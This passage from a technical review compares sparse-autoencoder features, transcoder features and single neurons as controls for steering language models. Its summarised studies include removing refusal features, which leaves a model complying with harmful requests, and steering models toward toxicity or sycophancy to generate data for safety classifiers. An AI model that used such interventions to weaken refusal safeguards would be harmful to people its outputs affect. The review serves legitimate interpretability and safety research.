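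Some of these organisations have since reduced their commitment. Google DeepMind wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and by February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated its SAE demo and API. The Qwen Team, meanwhile, has begun to use features during training, so the finished model needs no steering while it runs. To reduce unwanted language switching, the team penalises the activation of features for the wrong language during fine-tuning. To reduce endless repetition, it amplifies repetition features to generate bad examples, then trains the model against them.

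### What a dictionary can miss

McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how much of a model's activity SAEs fail to capture and how much this matters. Wider SAEs contain some features that narrower ones miss entirely. Adding an SAE's reconstruction error back to its output keeps these gaps from harming the model, but it also preserves any part of an unwanted behaviour that lies in the error. A developer could set every known feature for insults to zero and still leave some information about insults in the residual stream.

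A wider dictionary can also split a feature into narrower ones, as can happen with neurons when a model grows. If an insult feature splits this way, reducing all insults requires finding all of the narrower features.

The penalty on active features causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for insults and one for slurs, and every slur is an insult. To represent a slur, the SAE should use both directions, $\mathbf{d}_{\text{insult}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{slur}}$, which incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the slur feature learns the combined direction instead, the SAE can reconstruct the vector equally well with one active feature and a penalty of only $\lambda$. The insult feature then stays inactive on slurs, which researchers call absorption. The insult feature would still look correct on inspection, since it responds only to insults, but clamping it to zero would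 have no effect on slurs.

Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different random weights shared only about 30% of their 131,000 features. A feature that another run would miss can still be a good control, and the model may still represent a behaviour even if a search finds no feature for it. Gemma Scope 2 includes some dictionaries trained from several random starts so that others can check how much a result depends on the run.

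Finally, unlike neurons, which come with the model, dictionaries have to be trained for each model, and this takes more computation and storage as models grow. The encoder and decoder of an SAE with 81,920 features for 5,120 dimensions have about 840 million weights. SAEs of this size for all 64 layers of Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model would have about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire collected activations from one layer on 3 billion tokens, which filled about 33 terabytes after compression. At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight processors, collecting them takes about 60 hours, or six hours on ten such machines.

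### A test on a model with known components

Researchers usually can't check whether a dictionary has found the right features, because nobody knows what they are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model in which the right features are known. It has five layers and about 22 million parameters, not counting those for its vocabulary, and they trained it on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can write to the residual stream at each token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known write directions, the kind of sum that SAEs and transcoders try to recover.

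The neurons also appear to be meaningful. When given a description of a neuron based on its strongest activations, GPT-4o-mini predicted with 87% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on new text. Its accuracy was 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, so both could have represented the true solution. For each true write direction, they found the closest decoder direction and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match.

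| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the true direction | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Share of variance not reconstructed | 3.8% | 1.0% |

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the transcoder does better than the SAE because its task is harder. The SAE receives the MLP output it has to rebuild, while the transcoder has to compute that output from the MLP's input. Many sets of directions can rebuild the output fairly well, but fewer of them can also predict it from the input.

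This matters for steering because a push along the wrong direction has effects of its own. The squared cosine gives the share of the push's squared length that falls along the true direction. At the average values in the table, that share is about 50% for the transcoder and 22% for the SAE. A low reconstruction error therefore does not mean that the dictionary contains good directions for steering.

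The test may favour transcoders, since the MLP they imitated was built much like a transcoder. Transcoders still led when the match was no longer exact, with an average cosine of 0.661 against 0.378 when four features were active instead of eight. But current models mostly use gated MLPs, which a transcoder can only approximate, and nobody can run the same test on a large model whose true components are unknown.

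Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. About 20 of its neurons accounted for 80% of the response to a given sparse neuron, and each of them drew on about 150 sparse neurons. Removing one feature from the ordinary layer by adjusting neurons would therefore require changing about 20 of them, and each change would disturb many other features. With a good dictionary, removing the feature would require changing only one entry.

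### Side effects in small and large models

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much damage SAE interventions do outside the behaviour they target, which in this study was refusal of harmful requests. They tested the instruct versions of Gemma-2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off features associated with refusal, usually several hundred or more at once, and compared the result with steering along one dense direction in every layer. To make the comparison fair, they matched the size of the change each method made to the residual stream vector at each token, at about 15%, 20% and 30% of the vector's length.

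The table shows the models' scores with features switched off, relative to their scores under dense steering that disturbed the residual stream by the same amount. The mathematics test, GSM8K, consists of school-level word problems.

| Model | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 44 to 50 points lower | 12 to 19 points lower |
| Gemma-2-9B | from 9 points lower to 1 point higher | from 3 points lower to no difference |
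| Llama-3.1-8B | from 6 points lower to 3 points higher | no clear difference |

The smallest model lost much of its arithmetic ability at every level of disturbance. Luo and colleagues detected no loss in the two larger models except at the highest level. In the 2-billion-parameter model, most of the apparent effect on refusal was also illusory. At the highest level, one automated judge counted a change in 48% of the answers, but another, which checked whether the answer did what the user asked, counted a change in under 1%. For Gemma-2-9B, the two judges' figures were 22% and 17%.

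Gemma-2-2B has a narrower residual stream than Gemma-2-9B, but this can't be the main reason that switching off the same numbers of features damaged it more. Switching off 400 features affects at most 17% of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B, and this already did severe damage. Switching off 1,600 can affect up to 45% of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma-2-9B, where the loss was only 9 points. The prompts don't explain the difference either, since Llama-3.1-8B used the same collection as the smallest model. But the comparison includes only one small model, and its SAE may simply be worse.

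Controls with random features show that the choice of features matters more than their sparsity. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Features switched off | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 69.2% |
| 800 associated with refusal | 71.3% | 68.7% |
| 1,600 associated with refusal | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| 1,600 at random | 38.3% | 68.1% |

Intervening on random features reduced mathematics performance far more than intervening on the chosen ones, presumably because some of the random features are needed for reasoning. The damage barely showed in the knowledge test scores, so the random intervention would have looked harmless if that had been the only test.

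Luo and colleagues have no usable arithmetic result for Gemma-2-27B. They ran the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and it solved only 12% of the problems before any intervention. The finding that larger models suffer less damage to arithmetic therefore rests on the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models. Gemma-2-27B's text remained coherent in 98% of cases with 1,600 features switched off, compared with 88% under the weakest dense steering they tried, but that steering disturbed the stream about twice as much. The random control was not an equal comparison either, since switching off 1,600 random features changed the stream by only 2%, compared with 28% for the chosen ones.

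The comparison also depends on which layers dense steering uses. Dense steering in every layer spreads the disturbance across the model, while SAE steering concentrates it in one layer. When Luo and colleagues restricted dense steering to the SAE's layer in Gemma-2-9B, it changed the target behaviour more than the SAE did at every level of disturbance. At the highest level, it also left the mathematics score 12 points higher. They did not repeat this check in the other models, where the SAE's apparent advantage could also disappear if dense steering were restricted to one layer.

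Refusal was not confined to a few features. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the feature most closely associated with refusal changed at most 4% of the answers.

A developer is more likely to want to strengthen refusal, and SAE features did worse than a dense direction at this. Gemma-2-9B complied with 91% of the harmful requests in this test before any change. Reducing this to 30% lowered the mathematics score by 3 points with a dense direction and by 19 points with SAE features. Strengthening the features further led to even fewer harmful answers, but the mathematics score eventually fell to 4%.

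### Predicting side effects and choosing features

Measuring side effects for every feature in a large dictionary would take far too long. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them from properties that are cheap to calculate. The reasoning starts from how a small push along feature $i$ affects feature $j$ in a later layer:

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla u_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

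Here $u_j$ is the later feature's activation and $\nabla u_j$ is the direction in the earlier stream that it is most sensitive to. A push will disturb many later features if its direction overlaps with many of these sensitive directions. Pushing a feature should therefore have more side effects if its decoder direction has close neighbours or if it is often active together with other features.

Duan tested 300 features in each of four models. The correlation between the predicted and actual number of later features disturbed was 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the predictions did not steadily improve or worsen with size. The best single predictor was crowding among decoder directions in GPT-2 small, but in Llama it was the strength of a feature's direct effect on the next-token scores. The prediction therefore has to be refitted for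 each model and dictionary.

In Llama-3.1-8B, for the same effect on the output, features that Duan's method predicted to be clean disturbed 26% fewer later features than those it predicted to be messy. They did not act more consistently across different texts. In GPT-2 small they did better on both measures, but the difference in disturbance faded when Duan doubled the dose. This is a concern because useful control often needs large doses, and the prediction relies on an approximation for small ones. Duan's standard dose was small, and Duan did not try to change a behaviour with it.

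Choosing features by their effect on the target is difficult too. The usual method ranks features by how much their activations differ between good and bad examples, then uses the top $k$. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that success in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B levelled off or fell as $k$ rose from 100 to 1,500. When they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from the next 100, some of the resulting sets worked better than the top 100.

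They attribute this partly to feature splitting. If a dictionary has split a feature into several pieces, some may score highly while others rank too low to be selected, even though their directions and effects are similar. Their method takes the highest-ranked features and adds the nearest neighbours of each, giving less similar neighbours a smaller weight. The table shows the success rate at reducing toxic language.

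| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.5% | 62.8% |
| Dense direction | 70.8% | 67.9% |
| Features with the largest activation differences | 73.8% | 80.8% |
| The same method with neighbours added | 73.8% | 85.3% |

In Gemma, adding neighbours made no difference to this ranking method but raised the success of another from 71.3% to 75.5%. Features beat the dense direction in both models, and by more in the larger one, but the models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference. The fluency score fell slightly, from 4.11 to 4.00 in Gemma and from 3.92 to 3.84 in Llama. That score is based on short sequences of words, so it would not reveal a loss of arithmetic ability like the one Luo and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B.

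## Neurons and learned features compared on the same tasks

A developer choosing between neurons and learned features needs results for both on the same task in the same model. Most tests of features don't provide this because they compare features only with dense directions or random features, and most tests of neurons don't include features. In early direct comparisons, features clearly did better than neurons. Much of the difference disappeared when later comparisons measured neurons at a different point in the MLP.

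### Circuits made of features

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for one behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the circuit behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each unit contributes to this preference, kept the units above a threshold and set every other unit to its average value.

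Let $m$ be the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the result for the whole model, $m(C)$ the result with only the circuit left intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the result with every unit ablated, meaning replaced by its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Suppose $m$ is 6 for the whole model and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit that gives 5.4 alone has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the model gives 0.6 with only that circuit ablated, the circuit's completeness is 0.1.

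About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's preference, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the 2025 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues added Gemma-2-2B, for which the figures were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons. Taken at face value, the advantage of features over neurons grew from 15-fold to 100-fold in a model roughly 30 times as large, which would suggest that neuron-level control gets harder as models grow.

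These counts make the features look better than they are, however, because Marks and colleagues let a circuit include an SAE's whole reconstruction error as one unit. In Pythia-70M that unit is a vector of 512 numbers, so it can carry far more information than a neuron. When they removed the error units for the residual stream, the feature circuits reproduced much less of the behaviour.

They also used "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, including the outputs of attention and MLP layers, where there is little reason to expect features to line up with single coordinates.

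### Removing a gender shortcut

Marks and colleagues also used features to correct a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using Pythia-70M's activations on their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

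Their method, SHIFT, first finds the features that contribute most to the classifier's decisions, which in this case numbered 67. The researchers looked at the text that activated each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including one that promotes words associated with women. They then set those 55 to zero. The method needs no labelled examples beyond the biased training set.

Marks and colleagues planned to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They instead used labels from the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to detecting gender, and replaced those neurons' activations with their averages. The neuron method therefore used labels that SHIFT did not have. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means that it ignores gender. "Worst group" is the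 classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features, chosen by reading them | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased set | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
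| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Ablating features clearly worked better than ablating the same number of neurons. But if a behaviour involves 15 times as many neurons as features, ablating 55 of each is bound to favour the features. A developer would care more about the damage done for a given reduction in bias. The result shows that ablating 55 neurons is not enough, but ablating several hundred might have removed the shortcut with acceptable damage.

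The task may also have been too easy. According to the blog post *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, ablating just ten features of the word embeddings gave an accuracy of 85.6%, and 72.3% on the worst group. The embeddings come before the first MLP layer, so most of SHIFT's success came from a part of the model that has no MLP neurons to ablate.

The post reports an even better result without using learned features. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and training a classifier on an earlier layer gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was 86.5%. The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A reader commented that deleting words works only if the developer already knows about the shortcut, whereas inspecting features can reveal it.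 This is an advantage of interpretable units even when a cruder intervention works equally well.

The later *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) ablated SAE features in a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B, to reduce stereotypes linking demographic groups with professions and levels of education. After the ablation, the model could still recognise which group a name suggested. Features chosen by their estimated effect on the answer worked better for race and gender stereotypes about professions, while features chosen by correlation worked better for education. The paper emphasises the comparison between these two ways of choosing features, so it supports feature control at 9 billion parameters but provides little evidence about whether neurons would have done worse.

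### Measuring neurons before the down-projection

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama-3.1-8B with neurons in the strict sense, measured before the down-projection. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates but slightly larger than circuits of SAE features. Scoring the units differently closed the gap with SAE features.

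Both studies had started with integrated gradients. For each sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the researchers prepare a counterpart with a singular subject. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ on the original and $a'_j$ on the counterpart, its score is

$$\text{IG}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{a'_j + \frac{i}{n}(a_j - a'_j)}$$

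This score is the change in activation multiplied by the average slope of $m$ along the way. Suppose a neuron goes from 0 to 2, and $m$ doesn't respond to it below 1 but rises one for one above that. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 1, which is the true effect. Using only the slope at the end point would give 2. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which take ten backward passes through the model. The estimates can still be noisy in deep models.

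RelP needs only one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues published it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. It calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, in which the normalisation factors, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each gate stay fixed at their values for the current text. What remains is linear, except that each gated neuron still multiplies two quantities:

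$$\text{RelP}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial a_j}$$

The multiplication would cause double counting. If the two factors are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for the first and 3 × 2 for the second, or 12 in total. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever it passes through such a product. Arora and colleagues use the simplified copy only to rank the neurons, and measure faithfulness and completeness in the original model.

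With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness, and was similar in size to circuits of SAE features. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. So Marks and colleagues probably needed 50,000 neurons in Gemma-2-2B more because of how they defined and ranked neurons than because of how the model works.

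Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, so 200 is about 0.04% of them. The number of distinct neurons may be even lower, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Neuron 12056 in layer 19, for example, matters at the subject, at the preposition after it and at the last noun. Someone controlling toxic language can't use positions this way, because insults don't follow a fixed sentence template.

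Agreement is also a very favourable task for neurons, because there are only two possible answers, only one token matters, and the choice comes up constantly in ordinary text. The toy models suggest that such a feature would have unusually clean neurons. Toxic language is rarer and takes many forms, so the figure of 200 neurons for grammar is weak evidence of how many a model uses for insults.

The completeness results show that ablating the circuit removes the model's preference for the right verb, but Arora and colleagues did not measure what else the ablation changes. Their descriptions of the neurons suggest it would have side effects. The highest-scoring neuron at the last noun is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The layer-19 neuron is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on Spanish and Portuguese verb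 forms meaning "can". Zeroing either neuron would therefore change the model's activity in more than one language.

In another experiment, closer to a test of control, Arora and colleagues asked the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues had previously found matching groups of learned features in a different model. When Arora and colleagues multiplied a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. The sixth group, for the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer. Because they chose the factor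 separately for each group, the test does not show how reliably a fixed setting would work.

Like other gradient methods, RelP could also miss a neuron that matters only at high doses, such as Liu's multiplication neuron.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons make circuits as small as learned features do, neurons and features may partly be the same thing. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using 13 transcoders for dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

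A gated neuron has two input directions, which makes it hard to compare with a transcoder feature that has only one. But when the neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to the sum of its two input directions if its activation is positive, and to their difference if it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat every neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same neuron. (For some tests they raise the threshold to 0.7.)

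The table gives the results for Gemma 3. All four dictionaries have about 262,000 features. The third and fourth columns are for one layer, two-thirds of the way through each model. The last column uses the stricter threshold and averages over the second half of the layers.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Share of dictionary | Share of activity | Share of activity, later half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
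| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but account for most of its activity at this depth, because they are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the largest model, adjusting one of the transcoder's active features would usually mean adjusting something very close to a neuron.

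Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the growing share of neuron features in the dictionary to its fixed width. Larger models have more neurons per layer, so copies of those neurons fill more of the same-sized dictionary. This explains only part of the rise, because the 27-billion-parameter model has 3.1 times as many neurons per layer as the smallest model, but its share of neuron features is 6.3 times as high. The smallest model's dictionary has about 1.1 neuron features for each signed neuron, and the largest model's has about 2.3, so the largest model's dictionary must contain many near-duplicates, which its width doesn't explain.

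The trend in activity is even less reliable as evidence about scale. It is clear in the one layer, but the average over the later half of the layers goes from 48% to 53%, then 43%, then 55%. In the Qwen 3 models, the share of activity two-thirds of the way through the layers rose from 47% at 1.7 billion parameters to 56% at 4 billion, then hardly changed up to 14 billion. The share also depends on the dictionary's design. In Gemma 3 4B, widening a dictionary from about 32,000 features to a million roughly halved the share of its activity that came from neuron features, so a fair test of scale would widen the dictionary in proportion to the number of neurons.

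These results are good evidence that single neurons remain important units in a 27-billion-parameter model, but not that they become more important as models grow. A neuron feature isn't necessarily monosemantic, because a transcoder that copies a neuron may also copy its mixture of meanings. But neuron features were typically active about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so they may leave out some of the neurons' weaker and more mixed activity.

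The features that don't match neurons may still be useful. One way to judge them is to train the same dictionary twice from different random weights and count the features that appear in both. With TopK, a common design, two dictionaries of a million features for a layer of Gemma 3 4B shared only about 22,000 features, close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. Nearly half of the shared features were neuron features. But with JumpReLU, which the Gemma 3 transcoders in the table use, two dictionaries of 262,000 features shared about 67,000, while only about 13,000 features in each were neuron features. Most of those shared features must therefore represent something other than single neurons, though Shabalin and Piotrowski don't establish what.

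They also checked whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the real MLP does. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone matched the MLP equally well, while the other features reached only about 0.05. Non-neuron features may therefore be unreliable as controls, since they may describe the layer's output without reflecting how the layer computes it. However, the test covers only small changes, and steering often requires large ones.

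### Where dictionaries do better

Neuron features are much rarer in the first half of most of these models. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of the dictionary's activity rises from near zero in the earliest layers to over half by the middle. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons are more polysemantic, which would make them poor candidates for a transcoder to copy. Their suggestion agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' estimate that superposition is heaviest in the first quarter of the layers.

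Dictionary features also do better than neurons when activations are weak. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked which unit a further passage belonged to. When all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When the passages came from the whole range, it did noticeably worse with neurons. This matters for damping and ablation, which change a neuron's weak activations as well as its strong ones. An intervention that acted only above a threshold might have fewer side effects, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test one.

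Specific word pairs, such as "social security", show the largest difference. For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the unit in the first six layers that best detected it, and checked whether the passage that activated the unit most contained the pair:

| Model | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.6% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (mixture of experts) | 20.1% | – |

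The mixture-of-experts model has about 92,000 neurons per layer, nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B. This fits the idea that word pairs can have their own neurons if each layer has enough of them, although the models also differ in other ways. Results for dictionaries also depend on how they are trained. Another transcoder for Qwen 3 4B detected the pairs about equally well but passed this check for only 2.6% of them.

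A feature that combines several neurons can also be more specific than any of them alone. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, none of them specific to red. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to the colour. Turning down one of these features should have fewer unrelated effects than turning down all three neurons. This is only one prompt, but researchers invented dictionaries for cases like this.

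### Simple baselines for detection and steering

Word pairs are an exception among detection tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 detection tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, on subjects such as sentiment, programming code and toxicity. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that SAE features did no better on these tasks than logistic regression, a standard classifier.

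Shabalin and Piotrowski then used the same tasks to compare single neurons with single transcoder features. They scored each by its AUROC:

| Model | Best neuron | Best transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.856 | 0.845 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.834 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.811 | 0.762 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.833 | 0.794 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.851 | 0.806 |

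In all three families, the best single neuron did better in the larger models, which agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia. But transcoder features improved at least as much from the smallest model to the largest, so the neurons' lead did not grow. The largest model compared had 8 billion parameters.

A method that detects a behaviour well may not control it well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering, gives its main result in its subtitle, "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Arora and colleagues, whose lead authors also worked on *AxBench*, cite both 2025 papers as evidence that methods trained on labelled examples often beat learned dictionaries. This weakens the case for using SAE features as controls, but it does not by itself strengthen the case for neurons, because a dense direction trained on labelled examples is not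 a neuron either.

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Neural FOXP2*, arguing that neurons are the wrong place to intervene. A neuron correlated with Hindi may also take part in unrelated computations, they argue, so changing it could have side effects that look like an improvement in Hindi. They therefore use SAE features to try to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B without retraining it, although they call the features they select "language neurons".

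To find the features, they give the model prompts with the same meaning in English, Hindi and Spanish. Each feature gets one score for how much more active it is in the target language, and another for how much a small push along it raises the probability of words in that language over the first three tokens. They multiply the two scores, so a feature must score high on both to be selected. They then look for the main directions in which the selected features change between English and the target language, and steer along those directions in the lower and middle layers. They report better results in Hindi and Spanish on translation, question answering, inference and summarisation.

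Multiplying the scores is a sensible way to exclude features that merely accompany Hindi text. But in Saha and colleagues' formulas, the pushed vector is the SAE's reconstruction without its error added back, and they compare the result with the unmodified model. Part of the measured effect could therefore come from the reconstruction error rather than the push.

Their argument against neurons relies on superposition, so it is probably stronger for a rare behaviour than for languages. Languages are among the features most likely to have neurons that respond to little else, and Liu's Chinese neuron in Qwen3-4B shows that one neuron can be enough to switch languages.

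### Which comparisons test control

Probes and reconstructions only describe a model. Ablating a circuit shows that its units contribute to an answer, but a developer also needs to know what else changes. Two experiments by Shabalin and Piotrowski do more than describe the model.

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Zeroing those neurons cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 23.6%. To compare neurons and features directly, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same criterion to select 87 features from a transcoder for that layer. Removing those features' contributions cut accuracy to 30.6%, so zeroing the neurons had a slightly larger effect, with about a third as many units.

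Of the 87 features, 63 closely matched one of the neurons and 24 matched less well. Removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect. Removing all 87 did far more damage than removing the 63, which suggests that the 24 matter once the others are gone, although Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. Testing one group at a time can miss this effect, as it can with backup attention heads.

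The other experiment tried to reduce an unwanted behaviour in a large model. The instruct version of Gemma 3 27B often expresses distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers to a puzzle that has no solution. Shabalin and Piotrowski derived a direction for distress from such conversations, traced which neurons responded to it, and had Claude Haiku pick out 41 whose activity seemed related to emotion, about 0.003% of the model's neurons. They then multiplied the write directions of these neurons by −4, so each pushed four times as hard in the opposite direction.

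The share of conversations that a language model rated as clearly distressed fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on two standard tests of general knowledge and truthfulness did not change to three decimal places. This is a striking result for so few neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the edit on the same puzzles they had used to derive the direction, and they did not compare it with editing random neurons or transcoder features. Several of the neurons respond to apologies or guilt, so the edited model might also apologise less when it should, which neither test would detect. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that such an edit could hide a useful sign that something is wrong inside a model.

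| Comparison | Parameters | Neurons against features | Changes the output | Checks what else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender shortcut | 70 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verb agreement | 70 million to 9 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neuron features in dictionaries | 1 to 27 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Sparse probing | 1 to 8 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Addition | 8 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
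| Distress | 27 billion | Neurons only | Yes | Yes |

Only the gender shortcut experiment meets all three conditions, and it corrected a classifier built on a very small model, not the text a model writes. Someone could build a better test from the distress experiment by repeating it with transcoder features in the same layers, adjusting the two interventions until both reduced distress equally, and comparing the damage to other behaviours in each of the four Gemma 3 models.

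## Whether larger models resist every kind of steering

If adjusting neurons has less effect in a larger model, superposition is the obvious explanation, but larger models might also be less sensitive to any change in their internal state. If later layers in a larger model respond less to a neuron's output, adjusting that neuron will have less effect even if it is perfectly monosemantic.

Steering along a direction that spans many neurons helps to separate the two explanations, because it doesn't require a feature to line up with any single neuron. If the effects of steering a neuron and steering a direction both halve as the model grows, the neuron's smaller effect is not evidence about superposition. If only the neuron's effect falls, the feature has probably become harder to reach through single neurons.

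The usual dense direction is a steering vector. Researchers run the model on $N$ prompts that show a behaviour and $N$ that do not, and subtract the average residual stream at one layer:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{r}(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{r}(x_i^-)$$

Anything the two sets share cancels out. As the model generates text, the researchers add $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to the stream. A negative coefficient $\alpha$ steers the model away from the behaviour.

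### Signs of resistance

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards and away from refusal. Each question offered a refusal and a compliant answer, and they measured how much steering changed the model's choice. They tried every layer and recorded the largest effect, $y$, which fell as the parameter count $x$ (in billions) rose:

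$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points that fall and then level off, so the good fit is not evidence of an exponential law. The formula gives peak effects of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08, so nearly all of the fall is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase in model size changed the effect very little.

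Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra computation in larger models overwhelms the vector's effect. But they tested only one behaviour and did not vary the coefficient. Measuring the effect in probabilities could also exaggerate the trend. A push that adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but one of 0.95 only to 0.99. If the larger chat models already refused more reliably, the same push in log-odds would seem weaker in them.

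Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They steered the models towards unfaithfulness to a source text, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy to produce faulty answers for training safety classifiers. Useful answers had to show the fault, be coherent and differ from one another. They combined scores for these three qualities in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low.

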